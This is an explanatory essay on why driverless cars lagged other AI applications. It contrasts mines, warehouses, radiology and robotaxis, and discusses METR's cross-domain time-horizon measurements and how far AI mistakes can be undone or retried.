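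The mines made this possible by controlling the surroundings. A central computer assigns each truck a route along roads that the mine builds and maintains. Other vehicles carry transmitters that report their position, and people on foot stay out of the driverless area. If a truck detects something unexpected, it stops, and the worst result is usually lost production. So automation isn't necessarily slow when a task is both physical and very dangerous, as long as the operator can decide who and what enters the site.

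Perrone (2024), in *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines*, expects self-driving to become commercially viable on fenced industrial sites well before universal Level 5 driving. The paper deserves little weight as a forecast because its author runs a company in the automated vehicle business, wrote it with AI tools and chose many of its numbers by judgement. But its view of fenced sites is consistent with experience in mines, which had already been using self-driving vehicles for 16 years.

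In warehouses the danger is much lower. Amazon bought the robot maker Kiva Systems for $775 million in 2012 and filled its warehouses with machines that slide under shelves and carry them to human workers. Kiva's robots navigated by reading markers on the floor, in an area that people normally stayed out of. Amazon announced its millionth robot in mid-2025, so physical work can also be automated on a large scale.

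Amazon had more trouble automating what the workers do when a shelf arrives. To pick one object out of a crowded bin, a robot has to handle bags, boxes and soft toys in any position. Amazon sponsored competitions on the problem from 2015 to 2017. In May 2025 it presented Vulcan, an arm with a sense of touch that could handle about three-quarters of the types of items in its warehouses and ask a person for help with the rest. A robot that drops a bottle of shampoo can usually pick it up again, so Amazon could use an arm long before it was perfect. Grasping remained difficult even though it involved little danger, because the variety of objects is hard to control.

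General-purpose household robots have also been slow to arrive, even though they need no taxi permit and are far less dangerous than cars. iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner came much sooner, in 2002, and the company has sold more than 50 million robots. Early Roombas changed direction when they bumped into something, which works well for a small, slow machine but would be terrible for a car. General housework is harder to automate. When the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot, in October 2025, it planned to have remote employees guide the robot through chores it had not learned. Long delays can therefore happen without regulation or mortal danger, though robot hands present difficulties that steering a car does not.

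Radiology is an example of the opposite case, in which mistakes can kill but the software doesn't have to control a physical machine. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said at a 2016 conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because software would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 American training programmes offered 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology, a record. Hinton told The New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

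Radiology software made progress despite the failed forecast. By 2025 the US medical regulator had authorised hundreds of AI products for radiology. In a Swedish trial with about 80,000 women, published in 2023, AI support reduced the work of reading breast scans by 44% without finding fewer cancers. Radiologists remained responsible, and they also plan examinations, perform procedures and advise other doctors, which a program that reads scans can't do. Software has worked alone in narrower settings. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit received European approval for a program that reports on chest X-rays by itself, but only on those it rates as very likely to be normal. Robotaxi companies also limit where and in what conditions their cars drive so that the software can work alone.

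| System | Acts physically | Mistakes can kill | Operator controls the surroundings | Work done without a human in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine trucks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hauling, since 2008 |
| Warehouse robots | Yes | Rarely | Mostly | Carrying shelves, since before 2012 |
| Household robots | Yes | Rarely | No | Vacuuming, since 2002 |
| AI in radiology | No | Yes | Partly; scanners and patients vary | Some normal chest X-rays, since 2022 |
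| Robotaxis | Yes | Yes | No | Taxi rides in one area, since 2020 |

Five cases are too few to isolate a single cause, especially since their engineers had very different budgets. But they suggest that having a physical body matters much less than Karpathy's remark implies. Machines began working on their own early in settings where people could control the surroundings or tolerate mistakes, and robotaxi companies could do neither.

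### Mistakes that nobody can take back

Tesla allows a comparison within driving, because its customers' cars and its robotaxis face the same streets, pedestrians and weather, and run closely related software on similar computers. The company began giving some customers software for city streets in October 2020, with the driver responsible for catching its mistakes. It took the employees out of its first robotaxis more than five years later. The software improved over those years, but much of the wait was for software good enough to drive without someone who could correct it.

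A person who corrects a car has to act before the mistake takes effect. In most software work, the correction can come later. Suppose a coding agent succeeds half the time and an automatic test reliably identifies success. If the agent makes ten independent attempts, the chance that they all fail is (1/2)^10, or about one in a thousand, so retries raise its success rate from 50% to about 99.9%. Real attempts are not independent, and METR's results for GPT-5 included tasks that it failed every time. Retries still solve many problems and use only computing time, but a car that turns left into traffic can't retry the turn.

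Retries also help during training. An AI company can let a model fail at a programming problem thousands of times and reward the attempts that pass. A car company can do the same in simulation, but only for events the simulator represents accurately. It can't let real cars hit pedestrians to find out where the simulator is wrong.

Stopping helps only if the software recognises the problem early enough, and Cruise's car had less than a second before it hit the injured woman. At 30 miles an hour a car travels 44 feet every second, so taking an extra second to decide can be more dangerous than making a slightly worse decision immediately.

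The car also has to make decisions with the computer it carries. Perrone puts the computing power of a 2024 car at about 10^13 operations a second, roughly a hundredth of one high-end data-centre chip's, because of limits on space, electricity and heat. The paper estimates that a car needs about 10^16 operations a second and that cars won't have it for some 25 years. That estimate isn't credible as a minimum for driverless service, because Waymo was already running driverless taxis in San Francisco on the computers in its cars. It also comes from a planning method that searches through combinations of many moving objects, with rough discounts for shortcuts. Still, the onboard computer limits which models a car can use. Waymo's largest model won't fit in a car, while a company that answers questions online can run its largest model in a data centre and let the customer wait.

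Other people make all of these problems worse, because they react to what they expect the car to do, and the car has to predict those reactions. A pedestrian may change her mind when she sees the car slow down, and a driver may wave it through a junction or try to cut in front because he expects it to brake. Mine operators solved this by keeping pedestrians out, which a taxi company can't do in a city.

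Learning from driving on real roads is expensive. A safety driver paid $30 an hour in a car that averages 25 miles an hour costs $1.20 a mile. If the cars went 300,000 miles between police-reported crashes, as the average American vehicle does, the company would pay about $360,000 in wages for each crash. Developers of software agents, by contrast, can run thousands of copies at once on a test that takes minutes.

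The lack of a chance to correct mistakes probably explains more of the delay than the other features do. A supervised Tesla has a driver who can correct its mistakes and a driverless one does not, while the shortage of data on rare events and the behaviour of other people affect both. Each feature also makes the others worse. People who swerve unpredictably would matter less if a car could undo a collision, and rare hazards would matter less if a remote assistant had a minute to think about each one.

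### METR's comparison of nine domains

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* tried to measure how much faster AI was improving in some kinds of work than in others. It extended METR's time horizons from software to mathematics, science questions, computer use, video and driving. For most domains, the researchers took published scores on existing tests, estimated how long people would need for each question, and fitted the same kind of curve they use for software tasks.

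METR used another method for driving because nobody had a suitable test. It took data on Tesla's Full Self-Driving from FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys with two tracking apps. METR left out software versions with few miles, gave city and highway miles equal weight, and calculated the average distance between disengagements. It then converted distance into time by assuming speeds of 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. It counted an hour of driving without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task.

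METR assumed a constant failure rate, as Ord did for software agents, so the 50% horizon t follows directly from the average time between disengagements, m:

t = m × ln(2) ≈ 0.69m

Suppose a version of the software averages 120 miles between disengagements, half in the city and half on the highway. The city miles take two hours and the highway miles take one, so m is three hours and the 50% horizon is about two hours and five minutes.

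By this measure Tesla's software improved at about 0.6 doublings a year, or one doubling every 20 months. Most of the other domains improved much faster.

| Domain | 50% horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, competitive programming, mathematics and science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or a web page | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
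| Driving (Tesla) | From disengagements, so not directly comparable | About 20 months |

A horizon that doubles every 20 months, as Tesla's did, grows by about half in a year, while one that doubles every 4 months grows eightfold. Under a constant failure rate, each further nine of reliability would take five and a half years at Tesla's pace and a little over a year at the faster one. Driving still looks slow compared with software's average pace since 2019. METR (2026) re-measured that pace with a new suite of tasks and again got a doubling time of 196 days, about a third of Tesla's.

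The results for computer use also weaken the idea that driving was slow because it involves a physical body. Models were far worse at operating a computer than at writing code, and METR cites a finding that more than 75% of the failures examined on one test involved inaccurate mouse clicks. Yet their computer use was improving about as fast as their coding, with a lag of roughly two years. Clicking in the right place has something in common with physical skill, but an agent can retry a missed click, and a company can have it practise cheaply.

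METR described any single domain's result as fairly noisy. Tesla owners may also inflate the driving horizon by using the software only where they expect it to work. METR thought it was a bigger problem that Waymo, which was probably far ahead of Tesla, did not publish the data METR needed. Waymo had claimed thousands of miles between interventions since 2017, but METR couldn't tell exactly what those claims meant.

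Even a horizon based on Waymo's data might miss some of the company's progress. The distance between disengagements in its California test reports grew by only about 0.15 doublings a year between 2018 and 2022. But in those years Waymo also moved into San Francisco's harder streets and took the employees out of some of its cars.

The comparison may also exaggerate how fast the other domains were moving. Their data all come from benchmarks, which are usually easier than real work and easy to train on, while the driving data come from real roads. METR suspected that researchers tend to build benchmarks in areas where progress is about to happen. Some estimates of how long the tasks take people were also rough, and the trends are sensitive to them. For one set of mathematics problems, METR's Thomas Kwa timed his own attempts, and he estimated programming times from his memory of preparing for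 job interviews.

A tenfold error in every horizon would not by itself change the doubling time, which is affected only by errors that change from one version to the next. The finding that Tesla's software improved several times more slowly than models did on software and reasoning tests is therefore reasonably well supported. The exact ratio is not, and data from one company that had chosen to do without lidar can't support a claim about all driving. METR found no domain, including driving, in which progress was clearly slower than exponential.

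### Other work with the same features

Small differences between tasks can matter more than the domain they belong to. METR gives the example of games, where computers beat the best humans at chess in 1997, but at Go only in 2016 and at poker only in 2017 to 2019. So AI uses can resemble driving without involving vehicles, and some software does.

| Use of AI | Can people undo a mistake? | Is there time to check first? | How costly is data on rare failures? |
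|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code that a team tests before release | Usually | Yes | Low |
| Writing a mathematical proof that a program can verify | Yes | Yes | Low |
| Making changes directly to a company's live systems | Often not | Only if somebody holds the change back | High |
| Drafting a report on a scan | Until a doctor acts on it | Usually | High; a missed cancer may take years to appear |
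| Flying delivery drones over a city | No | No | High |
| Performing surgery without a surgeon in control | Often not | Sometimes | Very high |

Nursing resembles driving in that a nurse handles patients, responds to what they do, and may have only seconds to prevent a fall. Nursing and management are the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, and METR points out that its tests barely cover the key skills of either. On its website, METR says it expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

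Automated share trading shows that speed and irreversible actions don't prevent early use when an operator can limit the loss. Trading programs make decisions in fractions of a second, respond to other traders who are trying to outwit them, and can't reverse a completed sale. In August 2012 a faulty program at the American firm Knight Capital lost about $440 million in 45 minutes. By then, firms had been trading this way for years. They had abundant market data, could limit the size of an order, and risked money instead of lives.

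For many software agents, the operator can choose how closely the work resembles driving. If an agent drafts a payment and waits for approval, someone has time to check it. With direct access to the bank account, the agent can pay the wrong person before anyone checks, and retrying will send a second payment without recovering the first.
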